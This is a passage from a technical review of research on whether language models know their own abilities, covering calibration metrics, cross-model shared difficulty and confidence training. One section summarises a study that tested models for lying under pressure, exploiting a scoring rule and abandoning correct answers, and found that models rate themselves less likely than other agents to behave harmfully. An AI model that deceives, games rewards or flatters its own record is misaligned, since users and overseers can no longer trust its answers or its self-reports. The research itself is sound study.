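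The variation within single models is more informative. Sonnet's withdrawal score was 8 points on a test of learning invented words and 93 on a test that included comparing quantities. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers on all five tests, although nearly all of those answers were right. Cacioli ran each test only once per model, so some of the variation may be noise.

Blanket caution can also make two skills look more closely related than they are. Li and colleagues measured calibration and knowledge of limits on the same difficult questions. They scored calibration as 1 minus ECE. To score knowledge of limits, they asked each model after it answered whether it knew how to solve the problem, and counted how often its yes or no matched whether it had answered correctly. Suppose a model gets 20% of the questions right. If it states 20% confidence every time and always says no,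 it scores 100% on calibration and 80% on knowledge of its limits, even though it treats every question the same. A correlation between the two scores could therefore reflect only that some models are more cautious than others.

### Different results on different facts

In *The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 88 out of 100 on one confidence test, the best of eight models, and 41 on another, the worst. Oliveira describes this 47-point gap as good calibration within a task but poor prediction of difficulty across tasks. But both tests consist of short questions with single answers, such as how many subway stations New York has or who won the 1998 Nobel Prize in Physics. So even if the gap is genuine, it doesn't show that calibration on facts differs from calibration on other kinds of work.

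The two scores also come from different formulas:

$$S_1 = 50(r+1), \qquad S_2 = 100(1-\text{Brier}) - \text{penalties}$$

The first test has 24 questions, and $r$ is the correlation between confidence, on a scale of 1 to 10, and correctness. The second has 12 questions, with confidence from 0 to 100. A model whose confidence is unrelated to its correctness scores 50 on the first test, while a model that always says 50% scores 75 on the second, before penalties. The difference between the two scores therefore has no clear meaning.

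Models whose confidence barely varies lose up to 30 points in total penalties. Flash gave 100% confidence on 11 questions and 95% on the other, so it lost about 26 points. Oliveira set the penalty thresholds after seeing the models' results. Across nine combinations of thresholds, the gap ranged from 30 to 56 points.

The automatic marking also counted two of Flash's right answers as wrong. It rejected "Robert B. Laughlin" because the answer key had no middle initial, and "Lord Ismay" because the key listed him as Hastings Ismay. Correcting both gives Flash ten right answers out of 12 and raises its score from 41 to about 57. Without the penalties, the corrected score would be about 83, close to the 88 of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model on this test, although Sonnet's answers would need the same check. Oliveira puts Flash's score without penalties at 60 before any correction, but the published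 answers and formula give 67.

Flash's confidence varied usefully on the first test but hardly at all on the second. Three other models gave exactly the same confidence on all 12 questions. The scale may be the reason, since one test used 1 to 10 and the other 0 to 100, but the questions differed too. Asking the same questions on both scales would show whether the scale matters.

*Domain-level metacognitive monitoring in frontier LLMs* (2026), a much larger study, also found differences between kinds of question. It tested 33 models on 1,500 questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, with 250 questions in each of six domains. Every model whose confidence was better than chance overall did noticeably better in some domains than in others. Confidence was most informative on applied and professional knowledge (average AUROC 0.742) and least informative on formal reasoning and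 natural science. A model's factual calibration score can therefore depend on which facts a test includes. Before comparing calibration on facts with calibration on coding or introspection, researchers should measure how well calibration on one set of facts predicts calibration on another, because that sets a realistic upper limit for any correlation with a different kind of self-report.

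## Whether a model's confidence is about itself: 20 models compared

Language models tend to fail on the same questions, so a model can score well on a calibration test by estimating how hard each question is for language models in general, without using any information specific to itself. Kadavath and colleagues found weak evidence of this in 2022, when one of their two models predicted its own successes no better than the other model predicted them.

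Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested 20 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six benchmarks: SQuAD (facts from Wikipedia), MMLU-Pro (exam questions), LegalBench (contract clauses), MATH and Omni-MATH (competition problems) and SciCode (scientific programming). Before attempting a question, each model wrote brief reasoning and then answered yes or no to whether it could get the question right without extra help, such as the Wikipedia passage that normally comes with a SQuAD question.

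### One scale of difficulty

Suppose a cautious model says yes to the four easiest of ten questions and a bold one says yes to the eight easiest. Their answers correlate at only 0.41, even though the models rank the questions identically and differ only in where they stop saying yes.

To avoid this problem, Moran and Whiting used tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that a model answers yes when a hidden confidence score clears its threshold and no otherwise. It estimates how closely two models' hidden scores correlate from how often each model answers yes and how often both do. For the cautious and bold models, the correlation would be 1, because whenever they disagree, the bold model is the one that answers yes.

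Moran and Whiting then ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying scales that could explain the correlations among the models. Explaining them should take many scales if each model judges its own strengths and gaps, but only one if all the models use the same sense of difficulty. A single scale accounted for 55% of the variation in hidden scores on SQuAD and 48% on MMLU-Pro. The models differed mainly in their thresholds.

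One scale doesn't explain all the variation. On SQuAD, a second scale explained 29%, which Moran and Whiting attribute to noise from models that answer yes to almost everything or almost nothing. *LLM Metacognition*, an earlier account of the SQuAD work from their company, Pareto AI, reports that a second scale of about 25% appears even after shuffling the questions. But a chart caption there gives about 2% for the shuffled data, so it is unclear how well the noise explanation holds up. On LegalBench, the two leading scales were almost equally strong, at 36% and 31%. The mathematics and programming data violated the method's assumptions, and Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

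Pareto AI also tried to reproduce the pattern inside one model, Mistral-7B, by steering it, which means adding a single direction to its internal activity. Changing only the strength of that direction made Mistral's answers match those of any of 19 other models about 80% of the time. Some of that agreement is expected by chance, since two models that each answer yes to a random 80% of questions would agree on 68% of them. But the strength needed to match a model also closely tracked that model's threshold, as expected if the models share a single scale.

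*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on identifying a teenager's writing, and thresholds also stood out there. The models' average confidence ranged from 62% to 88%, and a confidence figure predicted which model had given it much better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

### When one model says yes and another says no

Two models can agree on which questions are hard while each model's confidence also reflects its own abilities. Moran and Whiting tested for this by measuring pairwise calibration. If both models' confidence reflects their own abilities, model A should do better than model B on questions that A predicts it can answer and B predicts it can't.

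Suppose A and B are asked the same 1,000 questions. Only A says yes on 200 of them, only B says yes on another 200, and on the remaining 600 they both say yes or both say no. Each model is right on 200 questions that the other gets wrong. The table shows three possible results for the 200 questions where only A says yes. The results where only B says yes are the same with A and B swapped.

| | Only A right | Only B right | Both right or both wrong | Pairwise calibration |
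|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong self-knowledge | 100 | 20 | 80 | 0.377 |
| Very weak self-knowledge | 44 | 36 | 120 | 0.037 |
| No self-knowledge | 40 | 40 | 120 | 0 |

The last column is Kendall's tau-b, a rank correlation. Each question gets a confidence difference (1 if only A says yes, −1 if only B does, otherwise 0) and a success difference on the same pattern. The calculation then compares every question with every other:

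$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{T_c\,T_s}}$$

$C$ is the number of question pairs that fall in the same order on both differences, and $D$ is the number that fall in opposite orders. $T_c$ is the number of pairs that aren't tied on confidence difference, and $T_s$ is the number that aren't tied on success difference. In the top row, $C$ is 142,800, $D$ is 37,200, and $T_c$ and $T_s$ are both 280,000, which gives 0.377.

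The average across real pairs of models was 0.037 on SQuAD, the same as in the middle row. It was 0.025 on Omni-MATH and 0.072 on MATH. These averages are above zero by more than chance would explain, but differences in overall ability can produce a positive score without any self-knowledge. If model A is compared with a model that always says no and always fails, A's pairwise calibration equals its ordinary calibration, including whatever comes from knowing which questions are hard for everyone. When Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar accuracy, the signal disappeared on every benchmark except MATH.

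They also calculated how high the scores would be if each model kept its own calibration but the models all found different questions hard. The real scores were well below this level, again except on MATH, so most of these models' calibration is shared.

### Contested questions

A shared estimate could still be accurate. Moran and Whiting scored each question on the main confidence scale and on the main scale of actual success, then correlated the two scores. They repeated this for only the contested questions, where 10% to 90% of the models answered yes and 10% to 90% succeeded.

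| | Correlation, all questions | Correlation, contested questions |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.591 | 0.230 |
| Omni-MATH | 0.431 | 0.075 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.376 | 0.189 |
| SciCode | 0.277 | 0.149 |
| MATH | 0.209 | 0.000 |
| LegalBench | 0.038 | −0.028 |

On SQuAD, shared confidence explained 35% of the variation in shared success across all questions, but only 5% across contested ones. The models agreed about questions that nearly all of them would get right or nearly all would get wrong, but their confidence was much less reliable on the contested ones.

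Part of this fall is automatic, because removing the easiest and hardest questions narrows the range of both scores, and a narrower range usually lowers a correlation. The size of the contested set is also in doubt, because Moran and Whiting report 1,015 contested questions on SQuAD but say they sampled only 1,000. In one exception, the correlation barely fell, from 0.360 to 0.344, when models had solved a MATH problem with the help of a worked solution and then judged whether they could have solved it without that help.

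For another test, Moran and Whiting picked a middling model for each benchmark, two for SQuAD, and asked each one for its yes or no 20 times per question. They compared the share of yeses with the average answer across all the models as a predictor of whether the chosen model would succeed:

| | AUROC, the model's own confidence | AUROC, all models' average |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 |
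| SQuAD, GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 |
| LegalBench, Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 |
| MATH, GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 |
| Omni-MATH, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 |
| SciCode, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 |

The average was the better predictor in six of seven cases, and the two were almost tied in the seventh. Models' confidence could still contain some information about their own abilities, because averaging cancels individual models' errors and could predict better for that reason alone. A stronger test would check whether a model's own confidence improves a prediction that already includes the average, but Moran and Whiting don't report one.

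The models' written reasoning also contained information that their final answers left out. On LegalBench, a simple formula based on features of the question and of Gemini Flash's reasoning, such as hedging words and length, had an AUROC of 0.788, compared with 0.474 for the model's own yes-or-no answer. Longer reasoning was a sign of failure on every benchmark.

### Solving while rating

On MATH, one model's greater confidence helped predict where it would do better than another, even when the two were about equally accurate overall. Nearly all of this signal came from pairs in which only one model had special training in step-by-step reasoning, and their median pairwise calibration was 0.129. Pairs in which both models or neither had that training showed no significant signal.

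The reasoning models often solved the problem when they were supposed to rate it. Moran and Whiting flagged a response as an attempted solution if it had at least three of five features: mathematical notation, words such as "simplify", phrases such as "therefore", numbered steps, and more than 120 words. A model that attempted a solution could work through an equation, reach a result and answer yes, while its partner judged only from how the problem looked. Moran and Whiting call the first approach computation rather than self-knowledge.

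They cite the lack of signal between two reasoning models as support. That evidence is weaker than it looks if both models solve most of the problems, because there would be few differences in success for their confidence to predict.

A user gets a better-informed estimate if the model tries to solve the task before estimating whether it can. But this saves no time when the attempt takes as long as the task, as it would for repairing a large program.

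### How much the test could miss

Yes-or-no answers hide differences in confidence. If model A is 95% sure of success and model B is 55% sure, both answer yes and the question counts as a tie. Moran and Whiting avoided percentages because models use them differently, but percentages might have revealed self-knowledge that doesn't change a model's yes-or-no answer. The pairwise comparison also used one answer per model, with randomness switched off, so it couldn't separate a firm yes from a marginal one. The 20-answer test helps with both problems, but only for one or two models per benchmark.

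The altered benchmarks are another problem. Without its Wikipedia passage, a SQuAD question such as "How many people attended the ceremony?" may be impossible to understand. Every model can detect that, so their confidence looks more alike than it would on clear questions. Moran and Whiting also removed the answer choices from MMLU-Pro and had a language model rewrite SciCode.

Other researchers have looked for private self-knowledge by training models to predict correctness instead of asking them for a yes or no. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict, from the question alone, which exam questions each of the two models would answer correctly. Llama predicted its own results with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%.

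Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that a comparison like this can hide self-knowledge. Their models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions, so signs that one model knew an answer were also good evidence that another did. They trained probes to predict a model's success from its own internal activity or from another model's, then compared the probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. The model's own activity gave the better prediction in all nine comparisons on factual questions, but had no advantage in mathematics.

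This is the best evidence against the claim that models have no private information about their chances of answering correctly, but the effect is small. The published differences imply that even a model's own activity predicted its success on these questions with an AUROC of only about 0.5 to 0.6. The advantage grew in the deeper layers, which fits a signal that comes from retrieving a memory. If so, there is little reason to expect the signal to help with a task that depends on reasoning. Ashuach and colleagues did not test coding.

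### What a shared estimate is good for

A model's confidence can help a user decide which factual answers to check first even if it isn't specific to that model. The average of many models has an AUROC of 0.75, which is good enough for this. Information shared across models can also improve confidence estimates. Xiao and colleagues trained one small model on the past successes and failures of eight models. Its predictions of whether Llama 3.1 8B's answers were correct had an AUROC of 0.890 and an ECE of 0.023, compared with 0.807 and 0.219 for Llama's own P(True).

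One model's answers can give a rough estimate of how hard a problem is for other models. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave models each mathematics problem in seven forms. The more a model's answers to a problem varied, the more other models tended to fail on it. This held even among problems the model had originally solved, with an average rank correlation of 0.49. Unstable answers can therefore also reflect general difficulty, and don't necessarily show that a model knows its own limits.

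A shared estimate is much less useful for choosing between models. In the invented example with a pairwise calibration of 0.037, a user who sent the 200 questions to A because only A said yes would get eight more right answers than if they had sent them to B. With strong self-knowledge, the gain would be 80. A shared estimate also doesn't reveal a gap that only one model has.

### Predictions of behaviour

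The same question applies to what models say about their conduct. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran 12 models (counting different reasoning settings separately) through nine tests of behaviours such as lying under pressure, exploiting a scoring rule and giving up a correct answer when a user objects. They then asked each model to predict how often it would do these things in different situations. The scores below are correlations between predicted and actual rates across those situations, averaged over models and tests.

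| What the model sees | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Models made better predictions when they saw the exact items, but asking a model about itself worked no better than asking it about AI agents in general. Each model's predictions fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own (0.25 against 0.27). The average behaviour of the other models predicted a model's behaviour better (0.53), without asking the model anything. Larger models' self-reports were not clearly better, though the uncertainty was too wide to rule out a modest improvement.

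Models did answer differently about themselves in one consistent way, predicting rates of harmful behaviour about 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer under pressure in any subject, although it sometimes did.

One of the nine tests, which asked models to predict their accuracy in each exam subject, comes close to testing calibration on facts. With the exact questions in view, the models' predictions had a correlation of 0.43 with their accuracy, compared with 0.40 when they predicted for AI agents in general. But only about 4% of the measurable variation in accuracy across subjects was specific to a model, so self-knowledge could hardly improve the predictions. It could have helped far more on a test of whether an airline's customer-service agent would break company policy, where about 97% of the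 variation was specific to the model. The correlation on that test was only 0.11, though each model's score was based on just seven situations.

When a model could see the exact items, its predictions about itself added a little to what the other models' behaviour already explained (a partial correlation of 0.12). Blandfort and Pawar caution that this could come from reading the items well rather than from self-knowledge.

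### Training models to forecast their accuracy

Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, tested whether models can estimate their accuracy on whole types of task rather than single questions. They tested 33 models that take images as input, using tasks such as counting objects, reading charts and judging distance. Each model received a task description and two examples, then estimated what percentage of 100 new questions it would answer correctly.

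A model could estimate its overall accuracy well but misjudge its accuracy on individual kinds of task. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted an average accuracy of 86% and achieved 87%, but it expected to do worst at finding small details in large images, where it scored 94%. The open models' estimates identified the harder of two kinds of task only 52% of the time, with pairs counting more if the gap in accuracy was large. The average accuracy of the other models identified it 94% of the time. So the open models did not even have a good estimate of which tasks are hard for models in general.

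Kim and Moon then trained each of three models on its own past accuracy and tested it on types of task that were not in the training data. As a control, they trained each model on a different model's accuracy instead.

| Model | Trained on | Average forecast minus actual accuracy | Picked the easier of two kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Nothing | +15.6 points | 48% |
| | Its own accuracy | +2.3 points | 53% |
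| | Another model's accuracy | −7.5 points | 61% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Nothing | +12.8 points | 57% |
| | Its own accuracy | −0.9 points | 48% |
| | Another model's accuracy | −9.1 points | 63% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | Nothing | +14.8 points | 50% |
| | Its own accuracy | +0.2 points | 68% |
| | Another model's accuracy | +7.6 points | 52% |

After the models were trained on their own results, their average forecasts were within about 2 points of their real accuracy, even on new kinds of task. In the control, training on another model's accuracy moved the forecasts towards that model's level, which shows that this improvement was specific to the model. But the trained models picked the easier of two kinds of task only 48% to 68% of the time, and two of the three did better at this after training on another model's results. The models had learned to forecast their overall accuracy, which a model can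 do while being almost unable to predict which tasks it will find difficult.

The missing information did appear once the models started answering. Kim and Moon gave each untrained model five questions of each kind, without marking its answers, and averaged the probabilities it assigned to its own words. After allowing for what the other models found hard, these averages had a correlation of 0.26 with the model's particular strengths and weaknesses, compared with 0.12 for forecasts made beforehand. Another model's probabilities on the same questions showed no such correlation. The confidence that the models stated in words right after answering had a correlation of only 0.13, so it left out most of this information.

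## Training one kind of self-assessment and testing another

Kim and Moon's training taught models their average success rate but not which tasks would be hard for them. Even so, training one kind of self-report and testing another can give stronger evidence of a shared skill than a correlation across models, because it compares the same model before and after a known change.

### Learning confidence from repeated answers

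*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, by Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, reports the most detailed experiment. They trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B on examples built from each model's own answers. For each question, they sampled ten answers and counted how many matched the most common one. If eight matched, the question got a consistency score of 0.8.

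These scores are too high because models often repeat their mistakes. Steyvers and colleagues therefore replaced each score with the model's actual accuracy on all questions with that score. On MMLU-Pro exam questions, for example, a score of 0.8 might correspond to an accuracy of 35%, so the model would learn to give its most common answer with about 35% confidence. The researchers also added up to five points of random noise in either direction, which led the model to use a wider range of numbers.

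The model learned to give its most common answer even when that answer was wrong, so its accuracy barely changed. The gains in AUROC therefore can't come from better answers.

Steyvers and colleagues used two tasks. In the rating task, the model answers one question and states its confidence. In the comparison task, it is given two questions and chooses the one it is more likely to get right. The training questions came from MMLU-Pro, GSM8K (school mathematics) and TriviaQA. The tests used new questions from these sets and questions from three sets not used for training, on medicine, law and common misconceptions.

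When GPT-4.1-mini was trained and tested on the same subject, its ECE on the rating task fell by an average of 0.57 and its AUROC rose by 0.17. On GSM8K, ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04 and AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76.

The choice of questions exaggerates the fall in ECE. Steyvers and colleagues left out many questions on which all ten answers agreed, and the model usually gets those right. GPT-4.1-mini answered 49% of the TriviaQA test correctly, compared with 84% of the full set. Its confidence before training averaged about 90%, so on the full set it would have been overconfident by roughly 6 points instead of 41.

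Steyvers and colleagues also trained the model on the raw consistency scores, without converting them to accuracy. Its AUROC was about the same, but its ECE was 0.27 higher. So the consistency scores were enough for the model to learn which answers to trust more, but it needed the conversion to learn which numbers to state.

### Carrying confidence to new subjects

The gains from training on all three subjects partly carried over to new ones. On medicine, GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.75 and its ECE fell from 0.23 to 0.18. On law, AUROC rose from 0.58 to 0.63 and ECE fell from 0.33 to 0.20. On common misconceptions, AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.73, but ECE worsened from 0.10 to 0.18. The model gets about 80% of those questions right, so training on much harder questions may have made it underconfident.

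Training on one subject at a time is a more direct test of whether confidence about facts carries over to other work:

| Trained on / tested on | GPT-4.1-mini: AUROC | GPT-4.1-mini: ECE | Llama 3.1 70B: AUROC | Llama 3.1 70B: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia / trivia | 0.75 → 0.83 | 0.41 → 0.08 | 0.73 → 0.74 | 0.27 → 0.11 |
| Trivia / school mathematics | 0.53 → 0.63 | 0.75 → 0.38 | 0.62 → 0.60 | 0.66 → 0.51 |
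| Trivia / exam questions | 0.53 → 0.55 | 0.61 → 0.20 | 0.51 → 0.56 | 0.54 → 0.32 |
| School mathematics / trivia | 0.75 → 0.71 | 0.41 → 0.10 | 0.73 → 0.74 | 0.27 → 0.19 |

ECE fell in every case, but AUROC usually changed little when a model was tested on a different subject from the one it was trained on. The one large AUROC gain, for GPT-4.1-mini on mathematics after trivia training, is hard to interpret because the model's accuracy on mathematics fell from 21% to 6%. Its confidence may have become more informative, or the few problems it could still solve may have been unusually easy to recognise.

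### Rating one answer and comparing two

Training on one task did not reliably improve the other, even though both require judging which questions the model can answer. After comparison training, GPT-4.1-mini's ratings on the three unfamiliar subjects had the same average ECE as before and an AUROC 0.02 lower. After rating training, its comparisons matched the consistency scores slightly less often.

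The results are less clear when the model's choices are scored against which question it actually got right. After training on ratings, this score rose from 0.66 to 0.74 on medicine and from 0.70 to 0.74 on law, but fell from 0.47 to 0.44 on misconceptions. Steyvers and colleagues report an average change of zero, which doesn't match these three figures.

Training on both tasks worked better for GPT-4.1-mini. On the unfamiliar subjects, its ratings' AUROC was 0.03 higher and their ECE 0.04 lower than after rating training alone, and its comparisons improved too. Llama's ratings improved by similar amounts, but its comparisons were worse than after comparison training alone (0.66 against 0.69). If the joint training pooled the two sets of examples, the models also trained on about twice as many examples, which could explain some of the gain.

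Steyvers and colleagues conclude that models learn rating and comparing as separate routines. But a model could use the same internal signal for both tasks and still need to practice expressing it in each form. Comparison training, for instance, includes no confidence numbers.

Human self-assessment is also partly general and partly specific to the task. Steyvers and colleagues cite brain research that found task-specific confidence signals at the front of the prefrontal cortex and signals common to several kinds of task near the brain's midline. This shows that limited transfer is compatible with some shared ability, though not that models work the same way.

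### Training on mathematics and testing on facts

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used rewards instead of worked examples to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on mathematics problems. The model stated a confidence $p$ with each answer.

To derive the reward, imagine a user who wants an answer only if the model's confidence is at least $t$. If $p$ is high enough, the model answers and gets 1 point for a right answer or −1 for a wrong one. Otherwise it abstains and gets $2t-1$ points, so abstaining pays more when the user is more demanding. Averaging over all values of $t$ from 0 to 1 gives

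$$R = 2pv - p^2 = v - (p-v)^2$$

where $v$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model gets a point for being right and loses its Brier score. Suppose its true chance of being right is 40%. It earns 0.16 points on average if it states 40%, but loses 0.09 if it states 90%. Whatever the true chance is, stating it earns the most.

Wu and colleagues then tested the model on SimpleQA's obscure facts. A smoothed version of ECE fell from 0.821 to 0.459, and AUROC rose from 0.561 to 0.704. The rise in AUROC means the model got better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones, in addition to lowering its confidence overall. But it was still very overconfident, with an average confidence of roughly 50% while accuracy stayed at about 6%.

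Some of the improvement might have come from practising mathematics, with or without a reward for calibration. Wu and colleagues don't report that control on SimpleQA, but Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, ran it on other factual questions. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 40,000 mathematics problems and averaged the results over five sets of factual questions:

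| Reward during mathematics training | ECE on facts | AUROC on facts |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.638 | 0.580 |
| Right answers only | 0.612 | 0.612 |
| Right answers and calibration (RLCR) | 0.354 | 0.666 |
| Right answers and calibration, with separate updates (DCPO) | 0.483 | 0.624 |

RLCR uses the same reward formula as Wu and colleagues. It raised AUROC by 0.086, but rewarding correctness alone raised it by 0.032, so more than a third of the gain needed no calibration reward. DCPO, which updates the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, added almost nothing to that. Results also varied by dataset. On WebQuestions, RLCR lowered ECE from 0.442 to 0.345 but barely changed AUROC (0.608 to 0.601).

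These experiments show some transfer from mathematics to facts, but this doesn't guarantee transfer from facts to mathematics. In UNCLE, for example, training on long answers helped with short ones much more than the reverse.

### Lower numbers or better self-knowledge

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, describe a clear case of a model learning to state lower confidence without gaining better self-knowledge. They had Qwen3-8B attempt each problem in a large set of mathematics problems 50 times. The confidence target for each attempt was the average of the model's success rate on that problem and the attempt's own result, counted as 100% if right and 0% if wrong. For a problem the model solved in 20 of 50 attempts, the target was 70% for a right attempt and 20% for a wrong one.

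On new mathematics problems, training on these targets raised AUROC from 0.719 to 0.799. On eight other benchmarks, mostly of factual questions, the model's calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.469 to 0.255, but its confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right, with AUROC falling from 0.657 to 0.612.

Wang and colleagues think the problem is that training on examples generalises only to a limited extent. When they added reinforcement learning with the RLCR reward, AUROC on the other benchmarks rose to 0.713 and ECE fell to 0.182. But Steyvers and colleagues also trained on examples, and AUROC rose on all three unfamiliar subjects. They had trained on three subjects instead of one, which may have helped.

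AUROC exposed the problem here. For yes-or-no answers, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, use a measure called type 2 d′. They ask the model a factual question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knows the answer. Then

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(h) - \Phi^{-1}(f)$$

where $h$ is how often the model says yes on questions it gets right, $f$ is how often it says yes on questions it gets wrong, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts each rate to a position on a bell curve. A score of zero means that the model says yes equally often in both cases.

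Simple agreement can be misleading. Gemini 3 Flash's yes or no matched its result on 91% of trivia questions, but always saying yes would have matched on 93%. Based on the published figures, it said yes on about 97% of the questions it got right and 88% of those it got wrong, which gives a d′ of only 0.68.

Park and colleagues trained small models to answer these yes-or-no questions about trivia. To check that the models weren't just recognising familiar names, they first taught one model facts about invented events. Trivia training then raised its d′ on the invented facts from 0.20 to 0.65, although simple agreement fell from 54% to 49%. So the model had become better at distinguishing invented facts it had learned from those it hadn't, which simple agreement did not show. This is good evidence of transfer, but only from one kind of fact to another.

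The gap between average confidence on right and wrong answers can also be misleading, because doubling every confidence score's distance from 50% would double the gap without changing how the answers rank by confidence. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026), training widened this gap but did not detectably improve meta-d′, which Liu and colleagues list among the measures that account for a model's accuracy. On science questions, meta-d′ changed by −0.04, with an interval from −0.46 to 0.42, so the test could have missed a moderate gain.

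None of these measures can show whether a model knows its own abilities or is only estimating how hard a question is for models in general. Separating the two requires comparing the model's confidence with other models' results, as Moran and Whiting did. Training a model to admit errors raises a similar problem, since a model that always says it made an error will admit every real one, even if it can't recognize its errors.

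### What carries over

The part of confidence that transfers best may be a sense of how settled the model is on an answer. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. They defined accuracy as the probability the model gives to the correct option, and read the prediction from an added probe instead of the model's words. They defined consistency as

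$$1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

where $M$ is the number of options and $H$ is the entropy, or spread, of the model's probabilities across them. If a model puts 97% on one wrong option and 1% on each of the other three, its consistency is 0.88 but its accuracy is only 1%.

On topics left out of the training, the correlation between confidence and accuracy averaged 0.73, compared with 0.04 for the untrained models' stated confidence. However, when the test was less similar to the training questions, the trained confidence followed consistency more closely than accuracy. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained on arithmetic and tested on similar arithmetic, its confidence correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. When it was trained on some medical topics and tested on others, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. It was often confident on questions where it reliably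 chose the same wrong option.

Yax and colleagues found that models learned early in training to track how consistent their answers were, and that this ability carried over to other datasets. The models learned to track accuracy later, and could do so only on questions similar to the training questions. On an unfamiliar question, a model trained this way could warn users when its answers vary, but not when it keeps giving the same wrong answer.

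Training on facts can transfer broadly when the goal is for a model to express how consistent its answers are. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), training Llama 3.1 8B on PopQA, a set of factual questions, raised its average score for faithful uncertainty from 0.60 to 0.84 across ten datasets. But this score doesn't penalise a model for sounding sure of a mistake it makes consistently.

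A model's internal activity may also carry a more general signal of whether its answers are correct than its stated confidence does. Ni and colleagues trained a small separate network to judge answers from Qwen3-8B's internal activity. Trained only on mathematics, it reached an AUROC of 0.726 on facts, compared with 0.666 for the confidence stated by the RLCR model. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found no consistent transfer between factual recall, logic and mathematics, but it tried to predict confidence before the model had solved the problem. Ni and colleagues used activity from the finished answer, which may be easier to judge.

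The closest test of transfer from facts to agent work also used an outside judge. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, trained a simple formula to predict an agent's success from the word probabilities recorded at each step. On questions that combine several facts, a version trained on short factual questions worked about as well as one trained on the multi-fact questions themselves. But on difficult science questions, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.304, compared with 0.102 for a version trained on those science questions.

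On GAIA, a set of tasks that require planning and tools, a formula trained on knowledge questions had an AUROC of 0.620. The average word probability in the agent's last step scored 0.607 without training, so training on knowledge questions added almost nothing. The best formula trained directly on GAIA scored 0.686.

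## Predicting one's own answers and reporting internal states

A model could know that it will probably answer a question correctly and still not know what its answer will be, much as people do when a word is on the tip of their tongue. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) tested these two abilities separately with two games. He took the idea from research on animals, which can't state their confidence but can skip a test they expect to fail.

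### The Delegate Game

Both games start with a baseline test. Ackerman gave 17 models from 2024 and 2025 a set of graduate-level science questions and 500 SimpleQA questions about obscure facts, and recorded their answers. He used multiple-choice and short-answer versions of each set.

In the Delegate Game, the model sees the questions again and tries to get the highest team score by either answering each one or passing it to a teammate. The prompt includes a made-up record of how often the teammate answered earlier questions correctly. A model that can sense its own confidence should answer the questions it knows and pass the rest to the teammate. It never has to state its confidence, so it can't succeed by imitating how people talk about being sure or unsure.

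A model could also do well by passing on questions that look hard. Ackerman therefore measured how closely the model's decision to answer tracked its baseline result after controlling for visible cues, such as the question's subject and length. For some models, he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

Many models still showed some weak ability. The highest partial correlation for any model on any question set was 0.3, and few models succeeded on all four sets. Newer models generally did better. Models were no better at judging their knowledge of facts than at judging their ability to solve reasoning problems.

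For models whose word probabilities are available, Ackerman also correlated each model's decisions with how evenly it had spread its probability over the answer options at baseline. The correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. This is a fairer test of whether a model uses its internal confidence, because it doesn't penalise the model when that confidence is wrong.

Misleading cues and fixed habits also influenced the models' decisions. Nearly 30% of the question features that predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models delegated more questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. OpenAI's models were generally reluctant to delegate. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped its team score higher than either member alone, by 5.4 points on the science questions and 8.6 points on the obscure facts.

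Ackerman controls for how hard questions are for people, but not for how hard they are for language models in general. A model could therefore succeed in the Delegate Game by relying on the shared sense of difficulty that Moran and Whiting found.

### The Second Chance Game

In the Second Chance Game, the model is given a question from the baseline test again. It is told that its earlier answer was wrong, whether or not it was, and asked for a different one. The model can't see its earlier answer, so it has to work out what it would have said and avoid that answer.

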